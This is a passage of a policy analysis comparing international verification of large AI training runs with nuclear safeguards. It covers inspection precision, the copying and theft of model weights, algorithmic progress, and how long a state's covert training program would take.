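- Direct inspection costs could be similar to those of nuclear safeguards, or lower, if the rules covered only very large training runs in data centers.
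- Governments should start with a limited system that they can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

These lessons depend on technology that Baker said still needed development. In his 2023 analysis, he assumed that features built into the chips would do much of the checking, but the later study found severe unsolved security problems with that approach. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, already had working scales and radiation detectors.

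IAEA methods that do not rely on radiation may be easier to copy for AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA verification tools. She gives open-source analysis and voluntary reporting as examples of tools that do not depend on measuring radioactivity or fissile material.

The IAEA's open-source system automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, which analysts then check. Krawec rates a version for monitoring AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or developer. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting, in which companies would publish details such as how much computing power they used, as medium. She rates the feasibility of a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each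 data center as low, because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

Krawec's ratings describe how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how well it would detect cheating. Public sources are unlikely to reveal a secret run at a publicly known data center, and a cheater would not report it. A hardware inventory would be much more useful against this kind of cheating, because compute accounting has to start with the number of chips. Inspectors can check the inventory by counting chips, without a radiation detector, but they need a government's consent. Krawec also recommends comparing public sources, companies' reports and inspectors' own measurements, as the IAEA does, so that a false statement in one is more likely to conflict with another.

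### When better inspection exposes more secrets

Consent to inspections is harder to get if inspectors might learn more than they need to. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring.

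To check a declaration, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites support its military. Over time, even brief compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

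Daley expects a feedback loop. Governments that fear spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Opponents of the agreement will then use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which will increase the fear of spying. Better tools for analyzing the monitoring data can also make the problem worse, because they help extract secrets as well as detect forbidden training runs.

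In the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections because seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they eventually signed did not ban underground tests, partly because of this dispute and partly because of other disagreements.

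Enrichment plants have commercial secrets too, and inspectors visit the centrifuge halls under negotiated procedures that protect those secrets. But much of the evidence is separate from the secrets. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder of uranium without learning how the centrifuges work. At an AI data center, the model, data and code are both the evidence inspectors want to examine and the secrets the owner most wants to protect. This makes Daley's concern more serious for AI than for enrichment.

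His feedback loop is an untested argument from history, and good engineering could weaken it. Compute accounting could run on jointly guarded computers that release only a yes or no answer about compliance. Daley calls for such systems, in which the inspected party can check what information leaves. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this protection would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

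### How much inspection would slow a hidden run

Governments that worry about secrets may accept less precise accounts. This would reduce the penalty, because a developer could hide more work without inspectors detecting it. The table shows how long a 10^26 FLOP run would take if the hidden work stayed below the level inspectors can detect. It uses the earlier assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, and the larger site has the reported capacity of Colossus 2.

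| Share of computing work that could go unnoticed | Site with 100,000 H100s | Site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no inspection) | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 290 days | 26 days |
| 1% | 8 years | 260 days |
| 0.1% | 79 years | 7 years |

Without inspections, hiding the run causes no delay. At the smaller site, accounts precise enough to detect 1% of the work would make a hidden run too slow to be worthwhile, so the developer would again have to consider building a secret data center. Larger sites need more precise accounts, because the same percentage represents more chips.

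Enrichment plants have this problem too. At a plant that receives 15 tonnes of uranium-235 a year in its feed, a consistent measurement error of 0.5% would amount to 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. But nuclear inspectors already achieve that precision, while compute accounting still relies on efficiency estimates that could be wrong by far more.

The penalty also depends on which runs a treaty prohibits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would use only 0.08% of a year's work at the site with 100,000 H100s, so inspectors would probably need information from insiders or from the chips themselves to detect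 it.

No international agreement currently sends inspectors into data centers to check for forbidden training, so using one as cover carries almost no penalty. A state would have much the same freedom with an uninspected enrichment plant. Uranium is physically easier to check than computation, but governments decide whether to allow checks. If they allowed precise accounting at every large data center, they could make the penalty as high for AI as it is for enrichment, where a state that wants to avoid detection has to build a second plant.

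## A product that can be copied

AI training produces a file that can be copied, rather than a quantity of material like enriched uranium. This difference affects how long a program has to stay hidden, what inspectors can recover once they find it, and how to measure the cost of secrecy.

### Why every bomb needs its own uranium

Each bomb needs its own uranium, so a state that wants ten bombs from highly enriched uranium needs about ten significant quantities, or roughly 50,000 SWU of enrichment.

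Inspectors can also count the material, as Iran's stockpile shows. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* puts Iran's highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg. At 60% enrichment, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has estimated that Iran could make as many as 10 bombs from it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

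IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. By November 2026, the agency could not locate Iran's highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran stores enriched material, but not what the vehicles carried.

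Even so, the old count would be useful if inspectors returned, because they could weigh what they found and work out how much was missing. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has enriched more uranium since then, but Iran cannot have turned the original 440.9 kg into a larger amount.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Copying a model takes very little time compared with training it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each one in a single byte:

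10^12 weights × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB)

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

With two bytes per weight, a connection of 1 gigabit a second could transfer the whole model in about 4.4 hours. By comparison, the 10^26 FLOP training run used as an example in earlier sections occupied 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

A copy of a trained model works as well as the original, and the owner still has the original. If inspectors find three copies, they cannot tell whether there is a fourth.

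### The penalty per bomb and the penalty per copy

For a bomb program, it is natural to divide the cost of secrecy by the number of bombs. The same calculation gives a misleading answer for AI. If F is the part of the penalty that a program pays once, v is the part it pays again for each unit, and n is the number of units, then

Penalty per unit = F ÷ n + v

For bombs, v is substantial because each one needs more secretly enriched uranium. For copies of a model, it is close to zero.

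The table uses invented figures for the bomb program, assuming that hiding it adds $100 million at the start and $20 million for each bomb. It assumes that hiding the training run adds $500 million, about the cost of a 50% markup on 29,000 H100s.

| Number of bombs or copies | Total penalty, bombs | Penalty per bomb | Total penalty, model | Penalty per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $120 million | $500 million | $500 million |
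| 20 | $500 million | $25 million | $500 million | $25 million |
| 100 | $2.1 billion | $21 million | $500 million | $5 million |
| 1,000 | $20.1 billion | $20.1 million | $500 million | $500,000 |

Hiding the model appears to cost either four times as much as hiding bombs or one-fortieth as much, depending on the row of the table. Neither ratio means much, because a second copy of the model on an idle disk gives its owner almost nothing, unlike a second bomb.

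A high penalty per bomb can keep an arsenal small even if it does not stop the first bomb. With AI, the penalty for secret training has to deter the first model, because it does not limit how many copies can be made afterward. Copying does not change the ratio between the cost of a hidden training run and an open one, since an open developer can spread its costs over just as many copies.

### When the hiding can stop

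A small enrichment plant has to stay hidden for as long as the state wants more uranium, while a training site has to stay hidden only until the run finishes. If searchers had a 20% chance of finding each site in a given year, they would find a 100-day run about 6% of the time and a plant that operated for ten years about 89% of the time.

That comparison is too favorable to the AI developer. A 40 MW training site is easier to notice than a small centrifuge plant, so its chance of discovery in any given year is probably higher. If the developer builds a new site for the run, it could also be discovered during the months or years of construction.

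After the run, the chips can go back to ordinary work. At $2 an hour each, 29,000 H100s would rent for about $1.4 million a day. Customers should be easy to find, since prices for computing time had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Renting out the chips is easiest for a developer that trained the model inside a declared data center, because one that used unregistered chips would first have to explain where they came from.

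A secret centrifuge plant is harder to return to civilian use than a data center. It could make reactor fuel, but the state would have to declare the plant before selling the fuel openly. The plant also leaves behind uranium particles. Baker sees no obvious equivalent in AI, so a data center that has gone back to serving customers may show no physical sign of the earlier training run.

### What a raid recovers

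A state loses its enriched uranium when inspectors seize it, but a developer whose data center is seized after training has finished may have another copy of the model elsewhere. Developers also save copies during training in case hardware fails, so even a raid halfway through might not erase the work already done.

Raiding an enrichment plant does not always recover the product either. Iran's uranium became impossible to locate after the attacks on the plants that had enriched it. But whoever finds the uranium can remove or dilute it and check the amount against the earlier count. No comparable check can show that a developer has deleted its last copy of a model.

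Leaks of model weights can be permanent. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organization RAND (2024) counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. RAND points out that securing individual copies has no value once a model is public.

A raid would still take away the chips the developer needs to use the model and train the next one. But inspectors who want to prevent a model from existing at all have to stop it before the training run ends, which gives them 100 days in the example.

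### The hardware needed to use a hidden model

A model does nothing until someone runs it on chips. The standard approximation for training, 6ND, includes about 2N operations per token for running the model forward and 4N for working out how to adjust the weights. Using the finished model requires only the forward part, so generating T tokens takes about

2 × N × T operations

Generating three times as many tokens as a model was trained on takes as much computation as the training did. Training a trillion-weight model with 10^26 FLOP would use about 17 trillion tokens, so the model would have to generate about 50 trillion to match that computation.

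In practice, generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. For chips running a model that generates attempts at problems during training, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5 to 20% of theoretical speed in its main text and 1 to 10% in its appendix. At 10%, an H100 performs about 10^14 useful operations a second, enough for the trillion-weight model to generate 50 tokens a second.

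The table assumes that each task needs 50 tokens a second without a break. That is close to 40 words a second, much faster than a person can read.

| Tasks at the same time | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 22 kW |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| 29,000 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,400 MW |

Halving the efficiency would double the hardware needed in every row. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce the amount needed.

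Sixteen chips is also about the practical minimum for running this model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone require 13 of them, and the model needs more memory for the text it is working on. Scher and colleagues would let no one keep more than 16 chips outside a monitored facility. That limit would do little to prevent small-scale use of a hidden model, but running a million tasks at once would take more power than the computers use at New Carlisle, the largest known AI data center.

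The amount of this hardware a covert developer needs depends on what the model is for. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and R&D. If half of the year-end capacity served users, each H100-equivalent supported about 1,100 of them. At that ratio, a government could give 100,000 officials a similar service with fewer than 100 H100-equivalents.

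But most of those users ask a few questions and leave. Models that work continuously on long tasks need far more compute. OpenAI planned to run its automated AI research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has in total, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A state that wanted a hidden model to do the work of a large research staff would need chips and power on a scale that inspectors could look for, and it would need them for as long as the work continued.

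Inference is easy to divide among sites. Separate tasks do not have to exchange updates, so ten small sites can do as much work as one large one. The same is largely true of centrifuge plants. Each inference site needs only enough chips to hold the model.

The same amount of work also takes less hardware over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run models on long, multi-step tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Some of that drop comes from new, smaller models that match older ones, so a developer with a single hidden model would not get all of it.

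### Why one run is seldom enough

The final training run is usually a small part of the work of developing a model. Developers first test ideas in smaller runs, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research and development computing at three companies.

| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
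|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures are for 2024. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, cover 12-month periods that ended in 2025. The MiniMax share is especially uncertain because it depends on a rough estimate for a family of video models. Without those models, the share would be about 12%.

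At these shares, the hidden period would be much longer than 100 days. The final run in the example takes 69 million chip-hours. If that were 9.6% of the total, the whole project would take about 720 million chip-hours, or 2.8 years on 29,000 H100s. If it were 22.6%, the project would take 1.2 years. The 100-day estimate covers only the final run, so it applies only to a developer that already knows what to train and how.

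A covert developer could probably skip some experiments by learning from published research or from other companies' models. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so their evidence is inconclusive. Some experiments might also be small enough to be legal under a treaty, in which case the developer would not have to hide them.

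Copying a model doesn't improve it, so the developer would face most of these costs again to train a better one. A hidden model may soon fall behind newer ones, and a developer that wanted to keep up would have to hide a series of training runs. Its program would then be more like an enrichment plant that keeps producing.

### Stealing a model instead of training one

Because weights are easy to copy, a state might steal a model instead of training one in secret. RAND describes weights as the combined result of everything that went into training, including computing power, data and improved methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. To use the weights, the thief would need only chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure the developer chose before training. RAND thinks a thief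 might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Nuclear espionage has never offered as complete a shortcut as copying a trained AI model. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. This saved research, but the Soviet Union still spent much of the time before it tested a close copy in 1949 finding uranium and building the plants to make plutonium.

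The closest AI equivalent of a stolen bomb design is a stolen training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers could protect such methods, which may take only a brief conversation to explain. A thief who learned one would still have to train a model.

| What the thief takes | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| A bomb design | Fissile material and the ability to build the bomb |
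| Fissile material | A bomb design and the ability to build it |
| A training method | Chips, data and a training run |
| Model weights | Chips to run the model, and its architecture |

A state can steal a model instead of training it in secret only if someone else already has it. If everyone else obeyed a ban, the state could steal models trained before the ban or under an exemption, but nothing more advanced.

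A state can also get fairly good weights without stealing them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that openly released models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. For a state that doesn't need the very best model, downloading an open one is cheaper than stealing a model or training one in secret.

Another alternative is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models for this purpose. Senior US officials have called the practice "stealing". Distillation still requires a training run. According to Transformer, nobody knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, came from distillation.

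### How well developers can protect weights

RAND's 2024 study set out five levels of security for AI developers, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Level 5 should withstand the most capable state intelligence services. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, the leading companies are broadly at level 3, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal staff but not states. Companies do not publish enough about their security for anyone to fully check this outside assessment.

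Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) write in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that copying even a very large weights file would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. Defenders therefore have to restrict access. RAND considers the file's size an advantage here, because large transfers are easier to notice or block than small ones. If a site's outgoing connection were limited to 1 megabit a second, transferring the 1 TB model out would take about 93 days instead of 2.2 hours. Most staff can also work with a model without being able to read its weights directly.

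Stronger protection makes a model less convenient to use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for running models at security level 5, with limits on outside connections and software changes, and tight control over who enters. RAND believes developers could build them with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because of these restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants to develop a standard for this level, so a covert developer does not yet have an established practice to adopt.

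### Why copying also hurts the developer that hides

A covert developer also has to worry about theft. If a rival copied its model, the rival would benefit from the hidden run without the penalty of hiding it. The developer might not notice the theft, because it would still have its own copy, whereas missing uranium would show up in an inventory. If it did notice, it could not complain without admitting to the run. The stolen copy might give a foreign government evidence of the run.

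With methods such as DiLoCo, every site normally holds a full copy of the model, so splitting a training run among 100 sites would give thieves 100 places to steal the weights. A state that splits its enrichment among several plants also has more places to guard, but a thief at one plant could take only the uranium there.

In some respects, a hidden model is easier to protect than a commercial one. It has no public customers, so competitors cannot freely query it to train their own models. RAND notes that companies are limited in how far they can isolate their models because they need to keep them available online. A covert developer that used its model in a single building could disconnect it from outside networks, which would also help hide the project.

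That advantage shrinks as the developer uses the model more widely. Tschirhart and Stockton argue that both nuclear and AI secrets become harder to protect after deployment. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told them that there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody can extract sensitive information from it, including its weights.

Protecting the training methods would be a separate expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that keeping these methods from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, separate supply chains, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare. A developer that wasn't hiding its project but feared foreign spies might pay for many of them anyway, so the concealment penalty should include only the additional security needed to keep the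 project's existence secret.

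## How much is enough, and for how long

The work needed to produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium stays at about 5,000 SWU, but the compute needed to give a model a particular ability falls as developers find better methods. A developer that wants only that ability can wait until a smaller, less conspicuous training run is enough, but one that wants to keep up with its rivals falls behind while it waits, because they are using the same methods on more chips.

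### How fast the compute requirement falls

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the savings to better algorithms, data and training techniques. Researchers usually call the combined effect algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor. If the factor is 3, an ability that took 9 units of compute two years ago takes 1 unit today.

The best-known estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given language-model ability falls comes from Ho and colleagues in 2024. Rahman gives their estimate as a factor of 3 a year, while *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses 2.8, which halves the requirement about every 8 months. Epoch AI's estimate from December 2025 is a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued for a higher rate. That range is too wide to plan a treaty around, because after two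 years an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would still take 10^26 at the bottom of the range but only 4 × 10^22 at the top.

The table applies the two middle estimates to the 10^26 FLOP run, with the same assumptions about each H100 as before.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3 times a year | H100s for a 100-day run | FLOP needed at 6 times a year | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
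| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 |

Most of the penalty for hiding a training run shrinks as the run gets smaller. After two years, the developer would need to hide 1 to 4.5 MW instead of 40 MW and would have less reason to split the work among several sites.

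A fixed ceiling on training compute also protects less over time. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would drop below Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after about 4.2 years. At a factor of 6, it would take 2.6 years. The 16 H100s that they would let anyone keep unmonitored perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, enough for the same ability after 5.6 years at the slower rate or 3.5 years at the faster one. The developer could then train the model without hiding any chips. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason an agreement between rivals cannot last indefinitely, because once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding one.

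These projections assume that research continues at its recent pace, which a strict treaty would try to prevent. Scher and colleagues want to stop advances in algorithms altogether. Rahman expects a treaty like theirs to fall short of that and, based on correspondence with them, assumes progress of 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the requirement would fall only to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and it would take about 15 years for 16 chips to be enough.

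*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past innovations and counts how many would have been possible under various limits on computing, such as allowing a researcher only 5 H100s. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although they may slow it somewhat.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario took nearly the opposite view, claiming that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both can be true if researchers can discover a method on a few chips but the method saves compute only in large training runs. In that case, the lower rows of the table overstate how small a hidden run could become.

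### Why a hidden model ages

A bomb built to an old design still works, so a state that spends ten years secretly enriching uranium loses time but ends up with a working bomb. The value of an AI model depends much more on the models everyone else has.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. Compute for leading models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year. Epoch AI also combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which the median leader has kept first place for about seven weeks. If leaders' training compute kept growing by a factor of 5 a year, a hidden developer with a fixed stock of chips would fall behind by a factor of 25 in two years, even if it learned every new method as soon as they did. If it learned none of them, and new methods made training 3 times as efficient each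 year, the gap in effective compute would be a factor of 225.

The four-month lag between the best closed models and openly released ones is a more practical measure of this penalty. Suppose a developer begins a hidden run that should match the best closed model available that day. If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download an equally good model four months later. A 100-day run would finish about three weeks before that, but a year-long run, which needs only 8,000 chips, would finish eight months after it. A state with a slow enrichment plant does not face this problem, because nobody gives away fissile material.

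*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* describes how small developers could eventually catch up. It compares a person who always spends $1,000 on training with a company whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The company's model pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in compute reduces the model's errors by less, so the gap later narrows.

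This argument is less encouraging for a covert developer than for a hobbyist with $1,000, because the hobbyist can keep buying better chips while the covert developer may be stuck with old ones. The comparison is also based on the models' loss, and a small difference in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. And the company would have the better model during the years before the gap closed.

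A ban would remove much of the disadvantage of delay for a hidden project. If open developers obeyed it, the best downloadable model would stop improving, and a hidden model that surpassed it would stay ahead for longer. Concealment makes little sense for a developer that only wants to keep up with today's open competition, but it makes more sense under a treaty that holds everyone else back, because even a slow project could eventually lead.

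### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer can have fewer chips to hide if it trains for longer, but only up to a point. If chips and methods are improving quickly, a run that starts later can overtake one already under way. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates when this happens.

They consider a developer that wants the most compute it can get from a fixed budget before a deadline D. It buys its chips on the starting date, S. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total is proportional to

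e^(gS) × (D − S)

The first factor rises if the developer waits, because chips get better. The second falls, because the chips have less time to work. The product is largest when D − S = 1/g, so a run longer than 1/g is worse than a shorter one that starts later. Better software and growing budgets give the developer further reasons to wait, so their growth rates are added to the sum:

Longest useful run = 1 ÷ (g for hardware + g for software + g for spending)

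Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Rahman uses recent factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending:

1 ÷ (0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253) = 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months

For a world with a strict treaty, he uses 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03:

1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years, or about 740 days

The treaty rates are guesses about how well a hypothetical agreement would work. If the treaty stopped all three kinds of growth, their rates would sum to zero and the formula would set no limit.

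The table adds intermediate cases. A factor of 1 means no growth. The last column shows how many H100s are needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in the time available.

| Situation | Hardware | Software | Spending | Longest useful run | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 months | 21,000 |
| Recent growth with faster software | 1.37 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.6 months | 27,000 |
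| Fixed budget | 1.37 | 3 | 1 | 8.5 months | 11,000 |
| Fixed budget and no new chips | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 months | 8,700 |
| Rahman's treaty assumptions | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 24 months | 3,900 |

A covert developer that bought its chips before a ban is probably closest to the fourth row. It cannot obtain better hardware, so its only reason to wait is the prospect of better software.

A treaty that succeeded in slowing progress would also make very long training runs worthwhile. In that case, shown in the last row, a developer could finish the same run with less than a fifth as many chips as in the first row, and average power use would fall from about 30 MW to 5.5 MW. Rahman acknowledges this incentive but notes that a longer run gives inspectors and informants more time to find it.

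The formula can include that risk. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same each year, and discovery means losing the whole run. The chance of finishing then falls exponentially with the run's length, so the rate of discovery is added to the other rates in the sum. A 20% chance of discovery per year adds 0.223. This shortens the longest worthwhile run from 24 months to about 17 under Rahman's treaty assumptions, but only from 4.5 months to 4.2 at recent growth rates. The risk of discovery therefore shortens hidden runs more when progress is slow.

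*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the formula with past training runs. Their lengths were consistent with all of the formula's limits except the shortest, but the data did not support its account of how researchers decide when to stop. The post also argues that two of the formula's assumptions are false. A defender of the formula replied that they still expect a limit of roughly a year as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. The reply also suggests that, in practice, developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing a model late. A covert developer has no public release to delay, so it might train for longer than a company would.

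The limit also depends on what the developer can change during a run. Sevilla and colleagues found that a developer that keeps adding new chips as its budget grows has no reason to wait for a larger budget. With the growth rates they used in 2022, this raised the limit from 6.5 to 10.2 months. Software progress still limited the run's length because they assumed that the developer fixes its training method at the start. Epoch AI later revisited the question using training times for 38 models released after 2020. It concentrated on the case in the table's third row, where hardware and software improve but spending does not grow.

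### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimate of how long a covert AI program would take. The group released its scenario in July 2026 and called for delaying superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A supplement models what would happen if China secretly kept some chips out of its agreement with the United States, called Plan A.

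The estimate has three main parts: the number of chips the program hides, the amount of computing everyone else has, and the time the program needs to catch up.

The Chinese covert program in the scenario's branch on that subject has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research and development. The world total was about 22 million at the end of 2025, so the scenario's figure implies ninefold growth in three years, or about 2.1 times a year, which is somewhat slower than recent growth in chip sales.

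Different accounts of the estimate give different hidden shares:

| Source of the figure | Hidden share | H100-equivalents, if the world has 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Supplement, 80% range | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Scenario's main text | no more than about 1% | up to 2 million |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% | 3 million |

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) traces the widely repeated claim that governments could locate 98.5% of chips to an Astral Codex Ten post, which the AI Futures Project did not officially endorse. The 1.5% left unlocated is just above the top of the supplement's range, so 98.5% is better read as a pessimistic case than as the group's central estimate. In their summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centers that owners could declare.

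The supplement's range assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both China and the United States act competently. It covers what China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, but does not account for the chance that someone discovers the program later.

In the scenario Hamamoto describes, inspectors start with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year they have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800. About 1% of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had retired the chips. Inspectors use satellite images to find half of these, and governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

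Running for 100 days, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations, more than three times the estimate for training Grok 4. Even with hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, they would draw about 425 MW before cooling. In the scenario, the program is under a hydroelectric dam, which would help with the power supply. The program could break a treaty's training limit within days, but in the scenario it would need more than a decade because its goal is much more ambitious. It aims to build an AI system that would give China a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

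Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert programs while they were writing, and the group says its uncertainty is still substantial. The result also depends on when the agreement begins. The scenario's pause starts about a year before AI could fully automate writing software for AI research. If governments waited until after that point, the group would worry much more about covert programs, because the hidden chips could run AIs that were already very capable researchers.

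### Why it would take a decade

One reader of the scenario calculated that the branch implies the covert program would not reach superintelligence until around 2044, and asked why it would need so long. If nobody intervened, the leading companies would get there in about 2031. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, so the program has only about one year of work left.

The AI Futures Project answered that computing power drives progress and that the covert program has very little of it. The program's 500,000 H100-equivalents are one two-hundredth of the 100 million that would otherwise be doing AI research.

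If the speed of progress were proportional to computing power, the last year of work would take the program 200 years. A decade or so therefore already assumes that extra chips bring diminishing returns, that the program learns methods from outside, or both. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

Years needed = (ratio of computing power)^b

Here b measures how strongly progress depends on computing power. This is an illustration and not the group's own model.

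| Hidden H100-equivalents | Ratio | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 | 5 years | 14 years | 41 years |
| 3 million | 33 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

With b at 0.5, the smaller program would finish in about 2044, as the reader calculated. But nobody has measured b for research of this kind, and reasonable guesses give anything from a few years to several decades. The program might also take less than half as long as it does in the branch if inspectors really missed 1.5% of the world's chips. Combining the 98.5% figure with the estimate of more than a decade, as Astral Codex Ten does, is therefore risky.

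Another reader pointed out that AI chips may mostly break after about five years of use. If chips failed at a constant rate and lasted five years on average, about 14% would still work after ten. The program would have to keep acquiring replacements while inspectors watched the supply, so it would probably take even longer than the group estimates.

Better algorithms could make the covert program much faster. Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all of their AI research, so the program would get most new methods without having to discover them. The group answers that governments would steer companies toward using more chips instead of finding more efficient methods, because a government can switch off a data center but cannot recall a published algorithm. Some readers doubted this would work. One expected regulators to slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. A podcast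 host who had interviewed Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, said Dean accepted that openness alone would not be enough and that regulation would have to do most of the slowing.

Small differences in the annual rate of algorithmic progress compound into large ones over a decade. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, they improve about 58-fold in ten years. If they improve 3-fold a year, the ten-year gain is about 59,000-fold. Any claim that a hidden program would need more than a decade therefore depends on research being controlled as well as chips.

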